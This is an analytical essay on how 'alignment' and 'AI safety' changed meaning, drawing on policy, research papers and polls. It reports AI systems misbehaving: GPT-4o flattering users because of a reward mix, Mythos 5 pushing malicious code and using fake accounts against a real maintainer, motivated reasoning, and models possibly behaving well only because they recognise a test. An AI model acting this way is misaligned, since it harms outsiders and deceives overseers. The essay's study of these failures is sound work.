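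California law gives "catastrophic risk" a fixed definition, which "alignment" still lacks. A company can call its chatbot aligned in whichever sense it likes, but it breaks California law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. California also requires a yearly review of whether to update its definition of "frontier model", a term that critics of the Bletchley summit had called a moving target. The required review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk".

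### Warnings in whole sentences

While legislators were defining terms, some of the people who had complained most about labels started avoiding them. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligent AI for general readers. The title is one word over Raemon's five-word limit, but it is a complete claim, and companies could not reuse it to market a chatbot as polite. Unlike "alignment", it has to be understood before people can reject it.

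A sentence like this has drawbacks that a label avoids. The title does not explain what "it" is, so someone who sees only the cover could think it means any AI. People had already objected to "notkilleveryoneism" on the grounds that a machine might take over and leave survivors, and the same objection applies to "everyone" in the title. A reader who puts the chance of disaster at 20% will disagree with the title but share most of the worry behind it. The 2023 extinction statement had avoided this last problem by saying only that reducing the risk should be a priority.

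In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better AI. The letter describes an action for governments to take, so people can agree with it without first settling what "safety" means. But "pace" is a mild word that doesn't specify a speed, so a company could say that it was already pacing its work. The meaning of "deliberately pace" therefore seems much more likely to change than the meaning of the book's title.

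By September, plain language about AI risk had reached Congress. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, wrote that he had been hearing for years about "the existential threat to humankind". He had to add "to humankind" because politicians had by then used "existential" for so much else. He also wrote that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents", which he called "science fiction come to life". He argued that Congress had already failed to regulate social media, and used the record of online harm there to call for action on the much larger threat from AI.

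### What policy covers in December 2026

Three federal proposals would go further than the state laws, though none had passed by early December 2026. In July, *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described that House bill as potentially the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI. Its sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since revised it, and in December Transformer compared the revised bill with Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would give the power to block dangerous models to a new regulator in the Commerce Department, which took "safety" out of its institute's name in 2025.

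The proposals differ in what companies would have to do. Schiff's bill would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them, whereas SB 53 only requires them to publish their assessments. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act is closest to the concerns of the 2010s, because it would make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways nobody intended, and would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. One Republican backs the bill, despite the word "safe" in its title.

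American policy therefore addresses both the original concern and the later ones, but it is firmer about some of the later ones. SB 243 specifies what a company's chatbot must do for a child every three hours. SB 53 mentions loss of control by name, but it lets each large developer decide which capabilities would make a model catastrophically dangerous and what to do about them. A company that publishes a weak plan, follows it and describes the risks honestly could probably release a very dangerous model without breaking SB 53.

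Most US state AI laws deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, but the federal government has dropped discrimination from its AI institute's remit and now polices its suppliers for left-leaning bias. In Britain, other government programmes handle bias, while the country's AI institute handles misuse and, according to Kyle's letter, dangers from the models themselves.

The effect of the state laws will depend partly on the officials who apply them. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. From 1 January 2027, the day New York's law takes effect, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, including a count of the models that deceived their developers.

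## Whether a well-behaved chatbot and a safe advanced AI are the same problem

A model that deceives its developer, and so adds to California's yearly count, could still be polite to every customer. Researchers disagree about how surprising that would be. Politeness and honesty towards a developer may come from the same training and tend to improve together. If so, a company that builds a better-behaved chatbot is also making progress on the problem MIRI described in 2014, and calling both problems "alignment" does little harm. If politeness can improve without honesty, the shared name will lead people to mistake success with chatbots for protection against a much worse problem.

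Methods may carry over from chatbots to advanced AI more easily than evidence of safety does. RLHF moved from video games to chatbots, so engineers will probably find later uses for what they learn from chatbots. A company can learn a lot about the next conversation from a million courteous ones, but perhaps very little about what the same model would do with a week of unsupervised work and a goal it could reach only by breaking the rules.

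### Casper's reply to Christiano

In December 2022, Casper replied to Christiano's warning that timid chatbots could turn people against alignment. He accepted the warning but objected to separating the work of preventing an existential catastrophe from the work of making near-term AI go well. His examples of near-term problems included self-driving cars, recommender systems, AI weapons, unemployment and bias.

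Casper thought these problems deserved attention for their own sake, and that the existential-risk community was making needless enemies by dismissing the people who worked on them. He also argued that technical solutions would carry over to more advanced AI. Making self-driving cars safe requires better ways to notice and handle unusual situations, and fixing recommender systems requires working out what people truly want rather than what they seem to want. Similarly, he argued that rules against discriminatory AI would establish what counts as harm and how victims can get redress, and that the resulting bureaucracy might later slow the release of more dangerous systems.

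Christiano agreed with most of this but did not want people to mistake his research for work on near-term problems. He was studying "mechanistic anomaly detection", which means looking inside a model for signs that it produced an answer in an abnormal way. A reader who thought the aim was to prevent car crashes would find many of his technical choices weird and ask why he did not investigate which failures matter most for cars. Another reader might support the research because of the same mistake, and Christiano thought it "kind of dishonest" to benefit from that.

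He mainly worried about two failures that self-driving cars are unlikely to have. An AI might learn to report what a person would say is true instead of what is true. Engineers can check a car's reports against the facts, but they may be unable to check an AI whose plan includes fooling them permanently. An AI might also recognise a test, behave well, and act differently once it believes it can do as it likes.

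Casper was unconvinced. He argued that every misaligned model has a bug, meaning that it does something bad in some set of circumstances, and he struggled to think of a tool that would find sinister bugs but miss ordinary ones. Another participant suggested a tool that detects whether a model is being truthful, which would not help with a self-driving car that drives badly because it cannot do better. Casper replied that the technique behind the detector could have other uses.

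Casper seems right about tools, since a method for finding faults in cars may well find faults in a superintelligence. But Christiano seems right about evidence, because cars don't change their behaviour when they are tested. Engineers could achieve a perfect record with cars and still have no practice in catching a machine that behaves better when it detects a test. In 2022 such a machine was mostly hypothetical.

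### Flawed code and hostile answers

The best experimental support for Casper's side came in 2025, when Betley and colleagues took language models that companies had already aligned and trained them further on a narrow task. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up, reports that each training example showed an assistant responding with code that contained a security vulnerability. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment" and found it strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and an open model named Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

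Training on secure code did not produce the effect, so extra training on programming was not the cause. The effect also did not appear when the researchers presented the insecure code as educational, as if a teacher had asked for a flawed program to show a class. The flaws alone therefore cannot explain the change. One plausible explanation is that the model learns what sort of assistant it is imitating. An assistant that quietly gives people dangerous code has bad intentions, and a model that has learned to imitate one may also produce what such a character would say about other subjects.

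If that is right, a chatbot's manners are connected with its willingness to harm its user, and Anthropic had good reason in 2022 to train against both insults and help with bank robberies. Training a model to be decent in conversation might also make it less likely to sabotage a program. But Betley and colleagues showed only that bad behaviour spreads, and good behaviour may not spread as readily. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the narrow training as eroding the models' alignment, which suggests that the alignment the companies had trained into them was not very durable.

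Another reason for caution is that a harmful model may be polite. Hostility in conversation can help reveal a model that writes dangerous code, but the effect was weaker in some models than in others. The AI that MIRI worried about in 2014 would also have had a reason to stay polite until it no longer needed to.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

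OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, which measure such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new signal probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

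Invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval makes up 10% of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.6 to 6.3, and training makes candour more likely. If approval makes up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4, even though an engineer who looked at either signal alone would see nothing wrong with it. The flattering answer wins whenever approval makes up more than about 29% of the total.

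Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery, and its safety tests focused on deliberate misuse. The company went ahead because of the users' reactions and later admitted this was a mistake.

The failure is a small example of the incomplete objectives that Russell warned about in 2014. It also fits Casper's remark about recommender systems, since a thumbs-up records what a user seems to want. Chatbots and advanced AI share this problem, so engineers who learn to combine reward signals well may be learning something that will remain useful.

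But the episode is discouraging as evidence about safety. The people who tried the model judged it well behaved, yet it was bad for some of them. OpenAI discovered the fault by releasing the model and watching how people used it over a weekend, then restored the old version. Its first statement described the repair as steps to "realign" the model, as one might realign a car's wheels. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery and to let behavioural problems block a launch. Releasing a model and correcting it afterwards suits a fault that users can notice and engineers can reverse, but no one could restore the previous version of an AI that had already taken control.

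### A model that gave the right answer and attacked anyway

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as was then standard for its tests, and Anthropic's general-release safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

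UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm. It defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including whether it respects the limits people have set for it. A flattering chatbot and an AI that attacks a stranger both fail by this definition, but the institute's experiments suggest that a model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another.

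In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run in a simulation. On a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. They stopped the run just before the attack and added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

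With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they compared in this way often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question, since three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

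Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this because they did not know how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, the same model can be a well-behaved chatbot and an unsafe agent. A chatbot answers questions, and InstructGPT's contractors could rank only answers. A company could improve those answers for years and learn little about how the model behaves after a hundred failed attempts at a task.

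The model's written reasoning was also unreliable. Mythos 5 often concluded, sometimes on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the maintainer's project contained a file meant for an AI coding assistant, and the model treated this as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers keep such files too. The researchers catalogued 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured whatever conclusions helped a model finish its tasks, though they describe their evidence for that cause as relatively indirect.

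If their suspicion is correct, the flattery and the attack have similar origins. Training rewarded users' approval in one case and completed tasks in the other, and each time the model learned to get the reward in a way that harmed someone. That supports Casper's view that we can learn about extreme failures from ordinary ones. But someone who had only talked to Mythos 5 about right and wrong would have had little warning of what it did.

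The researchers then checked whether the July incident was a one-off. They built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges in which a model that got stuck could attack an outsider, and tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
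|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |
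| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |

Opus 4.8 wrote so much that it reached the length limit in 153 of its 200 runs, so its rate might have been higher in longer tests. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of runs, so it might behave differently on the real internet. All the tests concerned cybersecurity, with the models' usual protections off, so they do not show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary work.

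### Safetywashing

If a model's good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of how it will behave in another, a company can raise the model's scores on alignment tests without making advanced AI safer. In 2022 people worried about AI began to call this sort of thing "safetywashing", after "greenwashing", in which a polluter advertises its concern for nature. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for presenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini apply it to companies' talk of distant catastrophes.

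Most of these researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement the year before. They wanted to know whether tests sold as safety tests measured anything that a bigger model would not improve anyway. Their method had three steps:

1. They collected language models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics problems and medical exam questions, and rescaled each test so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
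2. They found the weighted combination of these tests along which the models differed most. A model's capability score is the sum of its 12 rescaled scores, each multiplied by its weight. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models.
3. They ranked the models by capability and again by their scores on a safety test, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed.

The last step was to calculate Spearman's correlation between the models' capability and safety rankings. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models are in the same order on both lists except that the top two are swapped, those two are each one place off, so the sum of *d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100%, and a negative correlation means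 that more capable models tend to be less safe.

Ren and colleagues measured alignment with two popular tests. In MT-Bench, language models grade a chatbot's replies in 80 conversations. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. MT-Bench scores had a 78.7% correlation with capability, and Chatbot Arena scores had a 62.1% correlation. The ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so these alignment tests tracked capability about as closely as another capability test would. The correlations with the computing power used in training were nearly the same.

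By 2024 researchers who wanted to measure "alignment" could reasonably use two tests of which replies people or models prefer. Neither measures whether an AI would resist its operators, so the choice of tests is a sign of how far the word's meaning had drifted. Ren and colleagues repeat a complaint that alignment had become "business alignment", which means matching a model to customers' preferences about summaries and code. They list this among the intuitive arguments they consider unreliable, but their own figures lend it some support.

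Despite these results, alignment and capability have sometimes diverged. OpenAI's contractors preferred a small InstructGPT model to the far larger GPT-3, which no measure of capability would have predicted. Ren and colleagues mainly compared chat models, which had all had some training to follow instructions. Once every model has learned to do what users ask, the remaining differences probably come mostly from how capable each one is. A test that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since a more capable model may really be better at understanding what people want. But a company cannot cite a better score on such a test as evidence that its safety research is working.

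Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which safety tests would correlate with capability, and recommended that anyone who publishes a new test report the correlation. They also warned that a low correlation does not show that a test is any good.

The institute's 100 scenarios show that later tests can avoid the problem. Models attempted attacks more often as they grew more capable, with the rate rising from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, and from none for GPT-5.5 to 7% and then 32% for its two successors. A company could not have improved these results simply by building a larger model. But Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less, which looks like real progress on safety unless they had learned to recognise the test.

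### Seeming aligned and being shown to be aligned

In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026), Krueger argued that loose use of the word "alignment" makes AI look safer than it is. He first objects that it conflates making a model aligned with being able to tell that it is. He calls the latter "the assurance problem" and thinks it could be much harder. Developers train a model by rewarding and penalising its behaviour rather than writing goals into it, so they then have to work out what goals it has learned. Krueger thinks that when a company describes a model as aligned, it means only that the model seems aligned to its developers.

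Krueger believes other confusions have the same effect. People may hear that an AI tool follows instructions and conclude that they could hand over important decisions to an AI agent that acts on its own initiative. They may assume that methods that work on current models will work on a superintelligence, which could be clever enough to fake compliance. They may also think that aligned AI guarantees a good future, although an AI could be aligned with a company that cares only about profit.

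The word can also occasionally cause too much alarm. Calling a flattering chatbot "misaligned" makes a fault that OpenAI reversed within days sound like the first stage of a machine takeover. But companies have more reason to announce that a model is aligned than that it is misaligned, so Krueger is probably right that the word more often causes false reassurance.

Opus 5.5 is a good test of his argument. It made no attempted attacks in the institute's 100 scenarios, and its written reasoning usually gave the right reasons for holding back. On those results, a company could honestly call it well aligned. Yet XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues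 write that they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's more recent models did so much more often. This is the second of the failures Christiano described to Casper, though nobody has shown that Opus 5.5 would behave worse if it did not suspect a test.

GPT-5.5 also scored zero, but when it gave up on an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so it might have gone further if the attack had been easier. A table that listed only attempted attacks would show the two models tied for the best score. Calling both models "aligned" would not tell a reader that one may have recognized that it was being tested and the other may have lacked the skill to carry out the attack.

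The people who run such tests are usually careful about this. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes alignment evaluations as still "nascent" and explains that they are hard because they have to establish what a model will do, whereas capability tests measure what it can do. When some tests of whether models would undermine safety research gave favourable results, UK AISI warned that these were not enough to conclude that the models would never do so in real conditions. Anthropic published its own assessment of the Mythos 5 incident on the same day as UK AISI's. False reassurance is therefore more likely to come from the one-word summary than from the technical reports, which few customers or ministers will read.

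Krueger also says that nobody knows how aligned a model needs to be. Mythos 5.1 attempted an attack in about one run out of 300. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs, but a model that attempted an attack 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of making none in 300 independent runs (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A company that gave such a model 100,000 equally frustrating tasks could expect about 1,000 attempted attacks on strangers.

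## What counts of research papers and opinion polls show

If the word "aligned" gives people false reassurance, as Krueger believes, the effect might eventually appear in what researchers study and what the public fears. Several teams have counted thousands of papers on AI safety, and pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans what worries them about AI. Their figures bear on two of the four predictions of dilution, that research effort goes to the weaker meaning and that the public hears only the weaker message. However, most of the figures measure how common a topic or a worry is, not what people mean by a word.

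### How to measure a change of meaning

The simplest method is to count how often a word appears, but a count cannot reveal a change of meaning. Newspapers printed "pandemic" far more often in 2020 than in 2019, but its meaning stayed the same. Suppose ten papers use "alignment" one year, all of them about superintelligence, and 200 papers use it five years later. If all 200 are about superintelligence, the word has become more popular and kept its meaning. If ten are about superintelligence and 190 are about polite chatbots, the count is still 200, but the original sense has fallen from 100% of uses to 5%, even though as many papers use it as before.

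Another method is to compare the contexts in which a word appears in different periods. Software processes a large body of text from one period and gives each word a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words used in similar contexts get similar embeddings. Researchers treat embeddings as arrows and compare two of them by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If a word's embedding is (3, 4) in one period and (4, 3) in the next, the cosine is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, a small change. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and two models trained separately do not share the same axes, so researchers first have to rotate one model to match the other. *Measuring the Semantic Structure and Evolution of Conspiracy Theories* (2026) describes how to avoid this step by listing a word's nearest neighbours in each period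 and counting how many are on both lists.

In *DHPLT* (2026), a collection of texts from different periods, the five nearest neighbours of "AI" from 2011 to 2015 were "multiplayer", "NPCs" (characters controlled by the computer), "RPG", "animations" and "FPS", nearly all of them video-game terms. In 2020 and 2021 they included "chatbots" and "robotics", and from 2024 they included "generative", "ChatGPT" and "LLMs". The three lists have no words in common. "AI" stood for artificial intelligence throughout, but the sort of AI that people usually wrote about changed. A change in the neighbours of "alignment" would be hard to interpret for the same reason. Its neighbours might change from "superintelligence" to "chatbot" because people had redefined the word, or because chatbots had become the systems that people wanted to align, even if they still used Christiano's 2018 definition.

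The more elaborate method, which uses embeddings, is not obviously more accurate than measuring frequency. *Beyond frequency measures* (Liu, Gerdes and Deltorn, 2026) compares how the two methods rank scientific terms that had become significantly more common, using experts' judgments as the benchmark. The experts agreed with 31 of the 50 astrophysics terms ranked highest by frequency and 30 of the 50 ranked highest by embeddings. Liu and colleagues still think embeddings may pick up something that frequency misses.

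The slowest method is to read a sample and sort each use by hand, taking account of context, which matters a good deal in this field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of safety papers, found "robust", "control", "agent" and "explore" among the most prominent words in the papers' titles and abstracts. These words were prominent because many of the papers were about safe reinforcement learning, such as how a robot can try out new actions without breaking anything. Someone who saw only the list might think the papers were about machines escaping human control.

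### A count of 69,290 conference papers

The largest count comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which examined whether AI safety research deals with racism against Black people. Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of papers accepted by ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. Four of these cover machine learning, three language technology, and three ethics and society. They used a language model to classify each paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, and a second model to analyze the safety and ethics papers more closely. They dropped papers in which safety or ethics was only a side note. They did not search for keywords because "alignment" can also mean lining up two images, and "bias" can be a statistical term.

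| Year | Papers accepted | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The conferences nearly tripled in size, so the number of safety papers would probably have grown anyway. If safety papers had kept their 2020 share, there would have been about 99 in 2025 instead of 1,282. Ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213, or from about 5% to 6% of the total, so safety papers overtook them even though their overall share did not fall. At the machine-learning and language conferences, however, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2%.

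Silva and Oduro fixed their definition of safety in advance as research on "aligning, interpreting, or securing highly capable systems" against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They took it from the safety frameworks of leading AI companies and knew that it was narrower than the international safety report's. Using this definition, they counted papers by topic, whatever researchers called their work. The count should have stayed much the same if every researcher had replaced "safety" with "security" in 2024, and it should not have risen if the makers of spam filters had started calling their work AI safety. The growth to 6.4% is good evidence that the topic became popular, but it doesn't show whether the meaning of "safety" widened, narrowed or stayed the same.

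The models judged each paper by how its abstract presented it, so a fashion for describing familiar work as a contribution to safety could have raised the count. The least reliable step was deciding whether safety or ethics was a real goal of a paper. A different model made the same decision for 85% of papers, but since most papers passed this test, two models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most possible beyond chance. Chance agreement here was about 72%, so kappa was (0.85 − 0.72)/(1 − 0.72), or about 0.46, which statisticians usually call moderate. When the models disagreed, a human reader agreed with the original model in 29 of 34 cases. Mistakes like these could change the yearly figures somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain a thirteenfold rise in share.

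One of the study's findings does concern words. The second model also recorded whether each abstract described harm to people in the vocabulary of safety or of ethics, regardless of the paper's class. Of 254 papers that focused on race, 245 described racial harm in ethics terms, and only three used safety terms or a mixture. Abstracts used ethics terms even when safety measures had caused the harm, as in some papers that found that attempts to make language models less toxic can harm speakers of African American English.

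Silva and Oduro consider this a serious failing in a field that claims to protect humanity. They argue that whether a harm is called a "catastrophe" or a "bias" depends much more on who is harmed than on how severe the harm is. Their finding also suggests that, at least for racial harm, the meaning of "AI safety" widened much more in politics than in research. Harris included biased facial recognition in AI safety in 2023, and the first British and American safety institutes planned to work on discrimination, but researchers at these conferences hardly ever followed them.

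### Two studies that disagree about "safety"

Roytburg and Miller built their collection of papers differently, by searching 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. The safety list included "shutdown problem" and "power-seeking", but also "testing" and "validation", which could appear in almost any paper on machine learning. In a trial, the keywords matched about 91% of known safety papers, but also 41% of papers that were not about safety. A language model then removed irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Its instructions gave a new method to make language models less likely to generate harmful content as an example of AI safety research, so the study counted work on what chatbots say as part of safety.

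Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of these papers in their own collection and compared the labels. Their model gave the same label to 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as ethics, but to only 27% of the 1,882 papers labelled as safety. It put 31% of those safety papers under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics.

Much of this gap comes from Roytburg and Miller's deliberate choice to count general work on robustness as safety. Silva and Oduro, however, write that the papers they moved to general machine learning, such as those on conservative reinforcement learning, use safety vocabulary "in another sense". The two teams were both studying the divide between safety and ethics, and they mostly agreed on what ethics research was but not on what safety research was. Depending on the definition, all of those 1,882 papers or only about 500 could defensibly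 be counted as AI safety research.

Roytburg and Miller mainly studied who works with whom. They linked any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper, and found that 83.1% of the links joined authors in the same category. To test whether the two fields were farther apart than expected by chance, they shuffled the labels at random and measured the distances again. Five or fewer links connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

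The division is real, but less stark than the 83.1% figure suggests. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were connected within five links, so ethics researchers were about as far from one another as they were from safety researchers. Just over half of the authors in the network were classed as mixed because their papers matched keywords from both lists. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, but this share was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. This suggests that such dependence on a few people is mostly typical of a network with some very prolific authors.

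A map of co-authors also doesn't show what anyone means by a word, because co-authors can define "alignment" differently and strangers can share a definition after reading the same essay.

### The same problems for different reasons

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh came closer to comparing how the two fields use language. They assembled about 3,550 papers, half from each field. The ethics papers came from the two main ethics conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took the safety papers from their earlier review and from the publications of 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. The most distinctive words in the ethics papers included those for injustice, facial recognition and recourse (a way to challenge a decision). Safety papers more often used words for catastrophe, technical bugs and "backdoor" attacks.

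AI ethics and AI safety researchers also share several problems but study them for different reasons. Both want AI systems to be explainable. An ethics researcher typically wants an explanation that helps a rejected job applicant do something about the decision and makes someone accountable after a failure. A safety researcher wants to understand the inside of a model well enough to prevent the failure. Both fields also worry about misleading benchmarks, ethics researchers because the benchmarks may hide unfair results and safety researchers because they may hide dangerous abilities. Since the ideas are closely related, these differences in purpose are not evidence that the two fields use the same words in unrelated senses.

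Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model score how directly each paper engages with the other field and how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Based on these scores, they classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field. The standard was demanding, since the model was instructed to give even an ethics paper about RLHF or alignment the lowest engagement score unless it addressed what safety researchers think. Such a paper could use the word "alignment" without discussing why anybody had worried about superintelligence, which is one way the word could lose its association with extinction. The scores do not show how often this happened.

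Another of their results may be more direct evidence of drift. They computed an embedding for each title and abstract and found that the two fields had grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers came to resemble the average ethics paper. That would fit an expansion of "safety" to include present-day harms. But the fields would probably also have grown more alike if both had started to study the same chatbots, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that generative AI may be making all scientific writing sound more alike. The comparison also leaves out blog posts and forums such as LessWrong, where the existential-risk community worked out much of its vocabulary.

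### Has research effort gone to the weaker meaning?

Silva and Oduro's breakdown of their 2,182 safety papers is the most relevant evidence on this prediction. Interpretability, alignment training, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) account for 72% of the papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, the control of untrustworthy AI, or biological risk, even though the definition of safety was built around extreme risks.

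"Agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how intelligent agents behave, is probably the closest category to MIRI's 2014 agenda. The number of papers on it stayed roughly the same, with six in 2020 and about eight in 2025. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because other kinds of safety research grew, raising the total from 34 papers to 1,282. Whether this counts as dilution depends on whether the prediction is about the share of papers or the number.

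The 1.3% figure almost certainly understates how much research there is on extreme risks. Silva and Oduro counted only the main programmes of their ten conferences, leaving out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. People who fear extinction have always published much of their work in such places or on forums. The count would have left out a report like UK AISI's investigation of the Mythos 5 attack, although few documents are more relevant to loss of control.

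It is also hard to tell which meaning an individual paper serves. A technique for finding out why a model gave a certain answer could help developers to detect that the model is plotting against them or to stop it from insulting customers. Abstracts often don't settle the question, since 37% of the safety abstracts described no harm. Only 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, a category from which Silva and Oduro excluded abstracts that mentioned only catastrophic risk. Readers who agree with Casper that technical solutions carry over to more advanced AI could count most of this work towards the original goal, while those who share Christiano's worry about machines that can tell when they are being tested would count much less of it.

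None of the three studies can show that the word caused the change. Silva and Oduro observe that red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards grew as companies released chatbots, which would have created demand for such research under any name. The counts of conference papers also begin in 2020, when people had already defined "alignment" in several ways and "AI safety" had included accidents as minor as a broken vase for four years. Funders' records would provide better evidence. For example, a foundation might have set out to prevent extinction, invited proposals on "alignment", and ended up paying for more polite chatbots because the applications used the right word. A few dozen such cases would support the prediction better than an analysis of another 70,000 abstracts.

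### What Americans fear

Many Americans have evidently heard that AI might end humanity. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In September, Quinnipiac University found that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

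The two results are compatible because the questions were different. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably answer both that it is unlikely and that they are very concerned about it. Depending on which figure it chose, a newspaper could still report that either a quarter or three-quarters of the public takes the danger seriously.

Few of these people treat the danger as urgent. In The Argument's poll, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as one of their two most important issues, which leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did name it. Only 6% of all voters in the poll named AI, so roughly two-thirds of those who did so did not expect it to cause extinction and presumably named it for another reason. These estimates are rough because the percentages are rounded.

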